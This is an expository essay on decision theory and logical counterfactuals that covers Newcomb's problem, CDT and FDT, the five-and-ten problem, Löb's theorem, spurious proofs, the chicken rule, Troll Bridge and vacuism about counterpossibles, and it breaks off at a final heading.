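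Ordinary language doesn't settle whether they are right. Suppose you took both boxes from a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. Gallow observes that many of us can hear two sentences as true: if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would have $1 million; and if you had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected you to take two and you would have nothing. We reach the first by reasoning back from the choice to what must have led to it, and the second by holding fixed everything the choice doesn't influence. Causal theorists need the second reading to get their answer in Newcomb's problem.

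The physical recipe gives every option a value without using the agent's code. But someone who cooperates with a copy will object that it keeps the copy's act fixed while changing the computation that produces the act. The definition is clear enough, but the two sides disagree about whether a deliberating agent should use it.

### Which part of the agent to change

Even those who want a causal definition have to decide which part of the agent to edit. Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, works this out for causal Bayes nets, which Judea Pearl developed. A Bayes net is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. In her example, the season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people go to the beach. To find out how many would have gone if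 last Wednesday had been sunny, we keep the day at Wednesday, set the weather to sunny, ignore the season, and recompute attendance. Setting a node cuts it off from its causes and leaves the other nodes' conditional probabilities unchanged.

Once somebody has chosen which node to set, Pearl's method gives a definite answer. Salamon points out that an agent's choice could correspond to at least three different nodes, and that the answer depends on which one we set. We could set the action itself, or the agent's "innards", the physical circuitry that leads from what it senses to what it does. We could also add a node for the output of the abstract algorithm that the agent runs, with arrows to everything that depends on that output, and set that. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, takes this last approach.

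| What the agent imagines changing | Newcomb's problem, with a brain scan | Prisoner's Dilemma, same algorithm, no scan |
|---|---|---|
| Its action | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Its innards | Takes one box | Defects |
| The output of its algorithm | Takes one box | Cooperates |

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor scans the agent's brain, and she would have found something different if its innards had been different, so the second agent agrees with the third. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player can't scan anyone. The second agent's innards have no physical effect on what the other player does, so the second agent defects. The third agent thinks it sufficiently likely that both players run the same algorithm, so when it imagines a different output, it imagines both players producing that output.

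A commenter under Salamon's post described a predictor with a perfect record who looks only at a coloured dot on the player's forehead. Everyone with a red dot has had a mental defect that makes them answer "one box" to every question, and everyone with a blue dot has had a working brain. The commenter expected all three theories in the post to recommend taking both boxes, because the prediction depends only on the dot, and choosing differently wouldn't change its colour. So the theories disagree about Newcomb's problem because of how the predictor arrives at her prediction, not because of her accuracy.

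Only the first of the three diagrams requires no facts about how the agent works. For the second, we need to know how a predictor would respond to different circuitry. For the third, we need to know which other systems run the agent's algorithm, which normally means comparing their programs. Pearl's method can give us cooperation between copies only after we put the link between them into the diagram.

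### If the laws and the past are both fixed

The physical recipe has another problem, unrelated to copies. Suppose we change the agent's state at noon. In a deterministic world, either the state of the world before noon would also have been different, or something must have broken the laws of nature just before noon. Usually it doesn't matter which, because the payoffs don't depend on microscopic details of the distant past, but we can construct decisions where they do.

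In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines scientists giving their opinion on L, a proposition that states deterministic laws of nature. Raising an arm signals that L is false, and lowering it signals that L is true. You have strong evidence for L and want to signal the truth, so you should obviously lower your arm. But suppose L is true and you lower it. In any possible situation where the distant past is the same but you raise your arm, L is false, so you would also have signalled a truth by raising it.

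One solution is to keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. The philosopher Cian Dorr holds that, for ordinary counterfactuals, if you had acted differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been slightly different too. This solves the problem with the scientists, but Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, shows that the problem returns with a bet on the past. In the example, you are certain that the initial conditions were *c*. Bet *a* pays $10 if they were and nothing if they weren't. Bet *b* pays $1 if they were and $11 if they weren't.

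If we read the counterfactuals in Dorr's way, CDT recommends bet *b*, even though *a* looks like an easy choice. Suppose you take *a* and get $10. If you had taken *b*, the initial conditions would have been different, and *b* would have paid $11. Now suppose you take *b* and get $1. If you had taken *a*, the initial conditions would again have been different, and *a* would have paid nothing. So *b* is better in both cases. A similar bet on whether anything violates the laws raises the same problem for Lewis, who kept most of the past fixed and allowed a small violation shortly before the choice.

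Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, respond by distinguishing the counterfactuals relevant to a decision from those that aren't. Gallow prefers to change the account of counterfactuals. He wants to say both that the laws would have held and that the initial conditions would have been the same, since your choice influences neither.

He does this with small causal models. One model contains your choice and a variable for whether anything violates the laws. Your choice has no influence on that variable, so when we change the choice, the laws still hold. Another model contains your choice and the initial conditions, which stay at *c* when we change the choice. Gallow requires the variables in a model to be independent. The actual laws and initial conditions together entail your actual choice, so he doesn't accept any model that contains all three variables.

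Gallow's account gives up a rule that most theories of counterfactuals accept: if Q would have been true and R would have been true, then whatever follows from Q and R together would also have been true. On this account, if you had chosen differently, the laws would still have held and the past would have been the same, but we can't combine the two and conclude that you would have made your actual choice.

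Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, is not convinced. He expects two correct partial models of the world's causal structure to fit into a larger correct one. He also points out that, on Gallow's account, an agent should accept a bet that the laws hold and another that the initial conditions were *c*, but the account doesn't cover a single bet that depends on both, which Schwarz calls equivalent to the other two. The dollar amounts in his example don't quite add up, but a bet that paid the exact sum would raise the same difficulty.

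Another of Schwarz's objections seems to me more serious. Suppose the true laws belong to a family of two, and we replace the variable for the actual laws with a weaker variable for whether some law in the family holds without exception. This variable, the initial conditions and your choice can vary independently, so a model may contain all three. In Schwarz's case, such a model implies that if you had bet that a certain well-documented event never happened, you would have won. So what would have happened depends on which variables we put in the model, and Gallow needs a principled reason to keep the weaker variable out.

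### A bet on what one will do

Hedden uses a different bet to argue that decision theory should talk about counterfactuals and leave causation out. An act's value, on his view, depends on what would happen if you performed it, and he considers this a rival to CDT. Gallow sets out the bet in his reply. Let Q be the proposition that the laws and the initial state of the universe together entail that you take bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic. After subtracting the cost of each bet, the payoffs are:

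| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take bet A | win $1 | lose $10 |
| Take bet B | win $10 | lose $1 |

B is better than A by $9 in each column. You can't influence the laws or the initial state, so if we treat the truth of Q as fixed, we should recommend B. But nobody can take B while Q is true, because Q entails that they take A. Anyone who takes B therefore loses $1, while anyone who takes A in a deterministic world wins $1. The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the early universe corresponding to the perfect predictor.

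Gallow replies that almost all the founders of CDT stated their theories in terms of counterfactuals, so Hedden's theory is a version of CDT and not a rival. CDT's recommendation here depends on how we understand the counterfactuals. If the microscopic past would have been different, taking A would have made Q true, and every version of CDT recommends A.

On Lewis's account, the value of A depends on what you actually do. If you take A, you win $1. If you take B, then taking A would have required a violation of the laws just beforehand. The laws and the initial state would then not have entailed your choice, so Q would have been false and you would have lost $10. Hedden disputes this last step. He thinks the laws of that imagined world would still be deterministic, with an exception written in for the violation, so you would have won.

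In Gallow's version, let *p* be your probability that you will take A. The expected value of A is *p* − 10(1 − *p*), while B loses $1 in any case. A is better only if *p* is greater than 9/11, or about 82%, so you should take whichever option you are confident you will take.

This calculation doesn't use your code, so two agents who assign the same *p* get the same answer even if their programs work differently. But unlike the length of a salesman's route, the value of bet A depends on how likely you think you are to choose it.

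## What goes wrong when the agent's own proofs define the counterfactual?

Hedden's bet A gains value as the agent becomes more confident of taking it. An agent that relies on proofs about its own behaviour can have a worse problem. It may reject an option because it has proved the option is bad, even though the proof is valid only because the agent rejects the option.

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Obviously it should take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a proof-searching agent that takes the 5:

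```python
def world():
    if agent() == 10:
        return 10
    return 5

def agent():
    for text in all_texts(MAX_LENGTH):
        if proves_five_is_better(text):
            return 5
    return 10
```

The function `proves_five_is_better` accepts any valid proof of a statement of the form "`agent()==5` implies `world()==x`, and `agent()==10` implies `world()==y`", where x is greater than y. If the limit on proof length is high enough, the agent always takes the 5. We would expect the search to find nothing and the agent to take the 10, since `world()` returns whatever the agent picks.

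### Löb's theorem and the 10-dollar bill

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". Suppose P has a proof within the length limit. The agent then finds this proof, or another one that favours the 5, and takes the 5. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10. So if P is provable, P is true.

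To show that P is provable, we also need Löb's theorem: a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. This is surprising because anyone who trusts arithmetic would accept "if P is provable, then P" for every P.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose that S is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Together with S, this gives a proof of P, and by our assumption P is then true. We have now shown that if S is provable, then P. This is equivalent to S, so we have proved S. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

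The agent's formal system can repeat our reasoning about the two bills, since this only requires reading two short programs. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P", and by Löb's theorem it proves P. If the length limit is high enough for the search to reach this proof, the agent finds it and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The agent takes the 5 because it can prove that taking the 10 would get it nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the 5. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent has made no logical error to discover. A little uncertainty often doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can reason the same way about the case where it does.

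People can have equally strange beliefs about options they reject. In the comments on *Decision theory*, an online version of this material (not Salamon's post of the same title), Demski imagines somebody who knows they will take the 10 and might think they would have to be blind to take the 5. This belief does no harm, because they take the 10 anyway. The formal agent's absurd belief is harmful because it is about the better option.

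### Which searches are vulnerable?

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making their agent take the 5 when its search succeeds and the 10 when it fails, which favours the wrong answer. A less biased agent would look for any proof of the payoffs of taking each bill, stop at the first one it finds, and take the bill with the higher proven payoff. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the correct payoffs follow almost immediately from the code of `world()`.

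However, that depends on the world being simple. Suppose `world()` runs a long and complicated computation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof has to follow this computation to the end, while a spurious proof can skip it because the agent never takes the 10. The spurious proof may then be shorter, in which case the agent finds it first.

Slepnev's agent from 2010 avoids this in an easy world because it keeps searching for proofs up to the length limit. Once it has proved that taking the 10 yields 10, it would take the 5 only if it also proved that taking the 5 yields at least 10. As in Newcomb's problem, a consistent system contains no such proof. The Löb argument fails at the first step, because a proof that taking the 10 yields nothing would no longer make the agent take the 5. But if the proof that taking the 10 yields 10 is too long for the limit, the agent may have proved only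 what the 5 yields, and so take the 5.

An agent that acts only on valid proofs can still choose the worse action. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev builds an agent that gets its proofs from a separate program. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. If the agent receives a valid proof that some action yields u and that every other action yields at most u, it takes that action. The separate program searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, the program finds it and the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

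Slepnev calls this proof searcher malicious and concludes that valid arguments can make an agent choose arbitrary actions. But a programmer could build a similar searcher by accident, for instance by having it look first at actions likely to have short proofs. If the long computation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same searcher might lead the agent to the right action through a spurious proof.

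In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly when such agents go wrong. His agents have a halting oracle, so they find a proof whenever one exists. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

The agent always records either an action's true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If it can prove a false payoff for an action, it can combine that proof with the proof of the true payoff to show that it won't take the action. It can then prove every payoff for that action, including the first on the list.

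The Löb argument works only because the agent knows that it tries 0 before 10. Without that knowledge, the agent couldn't conclude from the existence of a spurious proof that it will record 0 for the 10, because it wouldn't know which proof it will use.

In the five-and-ten problem, if ties go to the 10, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the 5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the 10 is less than both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the 5.

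| First payoff tried for the 5 | First payoff tried for the 10 | Agent takes | Payoff recorded for the other bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | The 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | The 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | The 10 | 5 |

In the second row, the agent makes the right choice, but it does so because of a spurious proof that the 5 would pay nothing. The last row is the only one where the agent records the payoff we would expect for the bill it rejects.

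### Two truthful modules

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. In a commenter's example under *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, the agent takes 5 instead of 1,000 because its probability module assigns 99% to both "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and "action 2 implies a payoff of 5".

A better module differs from the harmful one only in giving the first 99% to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1,000". An agent with this module takes action 1 and gets 1,000. Each module's two conditionals are true, given what its own agent does. If we score the modules by how little probability they give to false statements, they do equally well, although one agent gets 200 times as much as the other.

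The commenter had once thought that such a score might be enough to pick out a good module. A reply in the thread concluded that a module can make only true statements and still be harmful, because true statements aren't always provable. But requiring provability only partly solves this, since the spurious theorem in the five-and-ten problem is both true and provable. Another commenter doubted that anyone could prove that an agent with a probability module works, because the proof would need assumptions about the module that our own mathematical intuition doesn't satisfy.

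### Playing chicken with the universe

The usual remedy is the chicken rule from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, under which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. Nesov worked out an explicit version in 2011.

With this rule, a sound system (one that proves only truths) proves at most one payoff for each action. In the five-and-ten problem, it can easily prove that taking the 10 pays 10, so it can't also prove a spurious payoff for the 10. The Löb argument no longer works, because a proof of P would now lead the agent to take the 10, which would make P false.

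One participant in the discussion with Demski and Garrabrant objected that an agent can't act against its own algorithm. Nesov answered that a program can be written to respond in any way to a prediction of its own action, including by doing the opposite. If it always does the opposite, it can never receive a correct prediction. The agent still follows its algorithm, but its response to a prediction partly determines which predictions are possible.

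Benson-Tilsen's agents need something like this rule. He proves that only one kind of search order guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are. For every action, the agent must first try to prove the highest possible payoff, or one higher than any possible payoff, as in the last row of the table. If the agent could prove that it won't take the 10, it could also prove that taking the 10 yields 1,000. It would then take an action for which it had proved a payoff of 1,000. No action yields that much, so a sound system can't prove that the agent won't take the 10.

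Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. An agent able to rewrite its own code might not keep the rule. The rule is also harder to state for agents that use probabilities. If such an agent immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability 0, this may only force the action's probability to be infinitesimal.

Garrabrant points out another weakness. The rule was designed for a system that draws every logical consequence of what it proves. A more limited agent might prove "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the 5". It could then use the combined statement to complete the Löb argument without triggering the rule.

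### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem in which the chicken rule itself causes trouble. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely, or go through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses the bridge "for a dumb reason", a troll will blow it up, which is worth −10.

In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic and takes the action with the highest provable payoff. Agents of this kind usually avoid spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, but here the agent can reason as follows:

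1. Suppose that the system proves that crossing pays −10, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if the system also proves a better payoff for crossing, which must be 0 or 10.
3. The system can then prove that the agent crosses and that the world returns two different numbers, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay −10.

So if the system proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, the system proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent wades through the stream.

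Demski objects to the agent's counterfactual, but not to this choice. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own system is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would explode. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

A version with probabilities also leads to a bad choice. The agent gives probability 0 to anything it can refute, and it immediately takes any action that has probability 0 (the chicken rule). Otherwise, it maximizes expected utility and stays off the bridge if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability 0. Suppose again that the agent can prove that crossing gives utility −10. Crossing then can't have the higher expected utility, so the agent would cross only because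 of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing gives utility −10, and it stays off.

If the agent gave the explosion a probability of *p*, crossing would be worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below one half. The argument also works if the explosion costs only 0.000001. Crossing would then be worthwhile unless the agent was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion, but the agent still refuses because the proof has made it certain.

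An agent that occasionally crosses at random may not discover that the bridge is safe, because the troll can treat exploration as another dumb reason for crossing and blow up the bridge whenever the agent explores. Demski sees random exploration as related to the chicken rule, because both ensure that the agent sometimes takes, or might take, an action it would otherwise rule out. Demski says one such learning agent might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, until it finds the Löb proof and stops.

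Even without a troll, an agent can learn the wrong thing from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a small random chance of theft, so stealing can look profitable when the applicant tries it as an experiment. But if the applicant would deliberately choose to steal, the interviewer would foresee it and not hire the applicant.

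*Troll Bridge* therefore leaves designers with a dilemma. Dropping the chicken rule exposes the agent to ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common, but if they keep the rule, a similar Löb argument can stop the agent from crossing a safe bridge. Demski says the problem may be too hard to solve, and that we may have to accept agents that are vulnerable to it.

Some readers doubted that the agent makes a mistake. One of them restated the argument informally, in a way that makes staying off the bridge sound sensible: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved my own consistency, so I must be inconsistent, and the bridge will blow up.

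Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that putting her queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she doesn't make the move. After some discussion, Demski conceded that a dumb-looking move can be evidence of more dumb moves to come. But he thought the reasoning becomes circular if the move looks dumb only because the player expects mistakes to follow it. He was willing to accept that the purely logical agent might be reasoning sensibly, but he still thought the agent with probabilities was completely wrong.

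### What does "spurious" presuppose?

The agent that takes the 5 has a valid proof and a true conclusion, yet everyone in this debate thinks it went wrong. They must be judging "if I take the 10, I get 0" by some standard other than the agent's own proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, that standard is easy to state: `world()` pays 10 to any program that returns 10.

Benson-Tilsen builds this standard into his model by assuming that the payoff depends only on the action and by giving each action a true payoff before he describes any search. He notes that an agent could evaluate its options correctly by asking what every possible policy would earn. He prefers the harder question of what follows from the agent's own output because he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction.

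This seems to favour the separability claim. An agent can be wrong about what it would get from an option only if there is a right answer, and the right answer can't be whatever the agent proves. The purely logical version of Troll Bridge also fits this view. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, every program that crosses gets 10, whatever its code. The problem is therefore fair, and the agent's estimate of −10 for crossing is 20 too low.

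*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* defends this sort of judgment in a similar case. Action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that action 1 yields 10. If it took action 1, it could therefore prove that arithmetic is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem would make arithmetic inconsistent. So the system proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The post argues that we should trust our intuition that action 1 wouldn't really yield 0.

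The reply is that this intuition comes from our own reading of a very simple program. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that correct counterfactuals look easy because we view the problem from outside. When we write down a world with a gap and try different agents in that gap, we have already separated the agent from everything else, but the agent can't observe where the gap is.

Slepnev had much the same worry when he distinguished "silly" from "serious" counterfactuals in his halting-oracle post, since nobody could say exactly how they differed. One commenter suggested calling a conditional silly if the shortest way to prove it is to disprove its "if" part or prove its "then" part. Slepnev answered that he could defeat any such test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. The same commenter suggested that a conditional is serious if we can prove it without looking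 at the agent's code. That condition may be sufficient, but it can't be necessary, because an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a rewritten copy of itself has to compare the two programs to discover that they match.

In Garrabrant's variant of the five-and-ten problem, two agents with the same source code each choose a bill, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Suppose both take the 5, and we ask whether the statement "if I had taken the 10, I would have got 0" is spurious. A causal decision theorist who holds the other agent's choice fixed will say it is true, but someone who thinks both choices would have changed together will say the agent would have got 10. So we can't call the statement spurious without first taking a side in the dispute that the separability claim was supposed to settle.

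The probabilistic version of Troll Bridge is harder still, because it isn't fair. A program that always crosses gets 10, but a program that crosses because of the chicken rule gets −10, so we can't define the payoff of crossing without mentioning the agent's code. When Demski says the agent should have crossed, he has to mean something like crossing for a good reason, which depends on how the agent decides. One commenter thought the agent's counterfactual would be correct for an outsider who saw it step onto the bridge, but not for the agent while it is deciding.

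A critic of separability can still explain why taking the 5 is a mistake. If we run `world()` with different agent programs, those that return 5 earn less than those that return 10. The critic can therefore call a proof spurious if agents that act on such proofs do badly. Under this definition, we compare programs and don't assign a payoff to the rejected option. But in Garrabrant's variant, we would still have to decide whether a new program replaces one agent or both.

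## Can there be a coherent theory of what follows if an algorithm gives another output?

In Garrabrant's variant of the five-and-ten problem, we can't say what the rejected bill was worth until we decide whether the other agent would have switched too. A general theory of logical counterfactuals would settle such questions. Given a program, an output it doesn't return and a description of the world, we could use the theory to work out what else would have been different. It should give a payoff of 1,000 for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the output of a rewritten copy should change along with the original's. Unrelated facts, such as the Earth having one moon, should stay the same.

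People already reason about mathematics in roughly this way. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) mentions the claim that P = NP, which means that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one. If this were true, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. That conditional would still seem reasonable after somebody proved that P and NP differ, but classical logic would then let us derive anything from P = NP, including that all encryption would be perfectly safe.

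### A graph with a node for the algorithm

One of the two attempts adds a node for the algorithm's output to Pearl's causal diagrams, as timeless decision theory does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, setting this node to "cooperate" gives a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" gives 1.

Once we have the graph, this is no harder than an ordinary causal calculation. The hard part is getting the graph from a description of the world that mentions only transistors or molecules. Somebody has to recognize that both players run the same algorithm, even if one program is in another language or its author has deliberately made it hard to read.

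As well as finding exact copies of the agent's algorithm, we need to find weaker connections and know how strong they are. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. We then have to add a node to the graph for the source of randomness, with an arrow to the opponent's action. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the opponent matched the agent only 70% of the time, the values would be 1.4 and 1.6, and the agent should defect.

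This opponent's program refers to the agent's output, so we at least know where to draw the arrow. But suppose the opponent uses a rough model of the agent that doesn't refer to the agent's program and only tends to give the same output. Soares and Fallenstein have no rule for whether the model's output would also change if the agent's algorithm returned something else. They say we need a better notion of how changing one logical fact affects another, but that is what we wanted the theory to provide.

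### Searching for proofs about any agent

If we had such a rule, we wouldn't need the graph, because the environment is itself a program and we could apply the rule to it directly. The other attempt uses proofs instead of the rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome, through the actions. It returns the first action for which Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes this action, the outcome follows.

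In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, the procedure starts with outcome 3 and finds no proof that either action leads to it. It then tries outcome 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and returns "cooperate".

This resembles Slepnev's agent, but Soares and Fallenstein intend it as a definition of the best available action, so it should work for any environment and any agent. They show that it fails for a program that always returns Low. In their example, the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1. The procedure searches for an action that provably leads to 3. Suppose it tries Med before High. Peano arithmetic easily proves that the program doesn't return Med, and therefore that if it returns Med, the outcome is 3. The procedure concludes that Med is the best action. If it had tried High first, it would have given the right answer, but only by luck,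 because an equally vacuous proof exists for every action the program doesn't take.

The problem disappears when the agent is the procedure itself. The procedure tries the best outcome first for every action, so the argument that protects Benson-Tilsen's agents with that search order also applies to it. The construction therefore works fairly well as a way for an agent to choose. But the separability claim needs a standard for judging other agents, and the construction doesn't work as one. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent that could have chosen High.

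Peano arithmetic may also be too weak to prove what an action leads to, especially if other programs are searching for proofs about this one. If the environment involves chance, there may be no definite outcome to prove. We could replace proofs with expected utility conditional on the agent returning a given action, but then we would be dividing by zero again for every action the agent doesn't take.

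Even when the procedure finds all the proofs it needs, the result may be unsatisfying. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, expects it to adapt to whatever the human writes, and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Given that the human writes 9, the agent can't do better. But the human wrote 9 because of what they believed about the agent's algorithm, so it isn't obvious that the 9 should stay fixed when we imagine the algorithm returning something else.

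### What FDT's formula takes for granted

Yudkowsky and Soares first try to define functional decision theory with an operator they call `true`. It would take a logical sentence, such as "this algorithm returns 1", and change the agent's probabilities to what they would be if the sentence were true. They admit that it isn't clear how to define this operator, so they give the agent a graph instead:

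```
FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]
```

Here *P* is the agent's probability distribution, *G* is the graph, *x* is what the agent has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. E is the expected value, and "argmax" picks the action *a* for which this value is highest. Pearl's `do` operation sets a node. CDT's formula sets the agent's physical act instead of the algorithm's output. It also conditions on *x*, whereas in FDT *x* determines which variable the agent sets.

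The expression FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) can appear on both sides of the equation without circularity because on the right it only names a variable in the agent's model. An agent can have a variable for its own output without knowing the variable's value.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. If we set the algorithm's output to one-boxing, the closed box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 990,000. If we set it to two-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.01, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. CDT sets only the act, which leaves the probability of a full box unchanged, so two-boxing is worth 1,000 more, as before.

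In this example, the difference comes entirely from an arrow in the graph, and the formula doesn't specify when to draw one. Pearl has an account of how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no similar account for logical dependence, and call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They give some easy cases. A scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's answers would have written a different answer if the calculator had displayed one. If that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. We can judge these cases because we know how calculators work and where their colours come from. An agent would need to reach such judgments from a description of the world.

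Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An agent also doesn't need to handle every counterpossible, only those about its own output. It uses the situations it imagines as tools for choosing, so they don't have to be complete alternative worlds.

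They find the comparison with mathematicians more reassuring than I do. Mathematicians don't yet know whether the twin prime conjecture or its negation is impossible. Once somebody proves the conjecture, "suppose it is false" becomes a very different kind of supposition. A deliberating agent may be in the same position as mathematicians today, but we also want to say, after running its program and seeing the result, what the agent could have done.

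### Whichever algorithm the agent uses

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks the problem is narrower than it looks. He is a causal decision theorist himself, but he grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. He writes its expected utility as

```
FDT(Δ, a) = sum over s of P( s || argmax over x of δ(Δ, x) = a ) · V(a, s)
```

Δ is the decision situation and δ is the agent's algorithm, which gives each option *x* a score. The expression after the double bar means that option *a* gets the highest score. V(*a*, *s*) is the value of taking *a* in state *s*.

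The double bar stands for imaging. When we image on a proposition, we move the probability of each state where it is false to the state that would have obtained if it had been true. When we conditionalize, we instead discard the states where the proposition is false and scale up the probabilities of the rest. CDT images on the agent's choosing *a*, while FDT images on the algorithm's outputting *a*, which shifts probability to states where the algorithm recommends *a* and the predictor has foreseen this.

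Kocurek points out that "the agent's algorithm" is ambiguous. If the winning number in a lottery is 4,817, that number could not have been even, but the winning number could have been, because a different number could have won. Similarly, if δ names one particular function, it could not have recommended anything else. But if "the agent's algorithm" means whichever algorithm the agent uses, its recommendation could have been different, because the agent could have used a different algorithm. Philosophers call these the *de re* and *de dicto* readings. On the *de dicto* reading, FDT doesn't need counterpossibles, and it still recommends one-boxing because the predictor would have examined whatever algorithm the agent had.

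Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a similar idea because the predictor has already examined the agent's real decision function. Kocurek's reading avoids this objection by supposing that the predictor examined a different function. This works for Newcomb's problem, but I am not sure it works for two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a factory made both players from one master program, perhaps a different program for one would have meant a different program for the other. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want to cover humans and aliens who arrive at the same decision theory independently. If the humans had adopted another theory, there is no obvious reason the aliens would have too.

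Kocurek accepts that the *de dicto* reading doesn't help an agent that is certain it would still be running δ if δ had returned something else. Hardly any human is in that position, since we have little insight into how we make decisions. A program that can read its own source code, as Slepnev's agent could, might be.

### When every answer is true

On the standard view, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part is true in the nearest possible worlds where its "if" part is true. If there are no such worlds, the condition holds trivially, just as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true when there are no unicorns in the room. So every counterpossible is true. Philosophers call this view vacuism.

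*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) uses the example of Thomas Hobbes, who believed that he had squared the circle. This means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, which is impossible. It seems true that we would have been surprised if Hobbes had done it, and false that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. Vacuism counts both claims as true because squaring the circle is impossible.

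Vacuism doesn't help an agent choose. Like the material conditional, it makes every claim about the payoff true for an output that the program doesn't return. Using expected utility doesn't solve this problem. If we read the double bar in Kocurek's formula as the probability of a counterfactual, as he does for simplicity, "the box would have been full" and "the box would have been empty" both have probability 1 for such an output. Two-boxing then scores 1,001,000 + 1,000 = 1,002,000, which is more money than the two boxes could contain.

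The philosopher Timothy Williamson nevertheless defends vacuism because it allows a stronger logic, which doesn't have to give up general rules of inference to accommodate impossible cases. Huang and Wen mention the reply that the vacuist's conditionals can be translated so that every theorem of the vacuist logic becomes a theorem of a non-vacuist one.

A vacuist could also say that we are asking too much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, philosophers originally developed similarity analyses mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, not to say when particular ones are true. A theory on which all counterpossibles are true may be a good theory of "if" in English, but then an agent needs some other conditional to compare its outputs.

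### Which impossible world is nearest?

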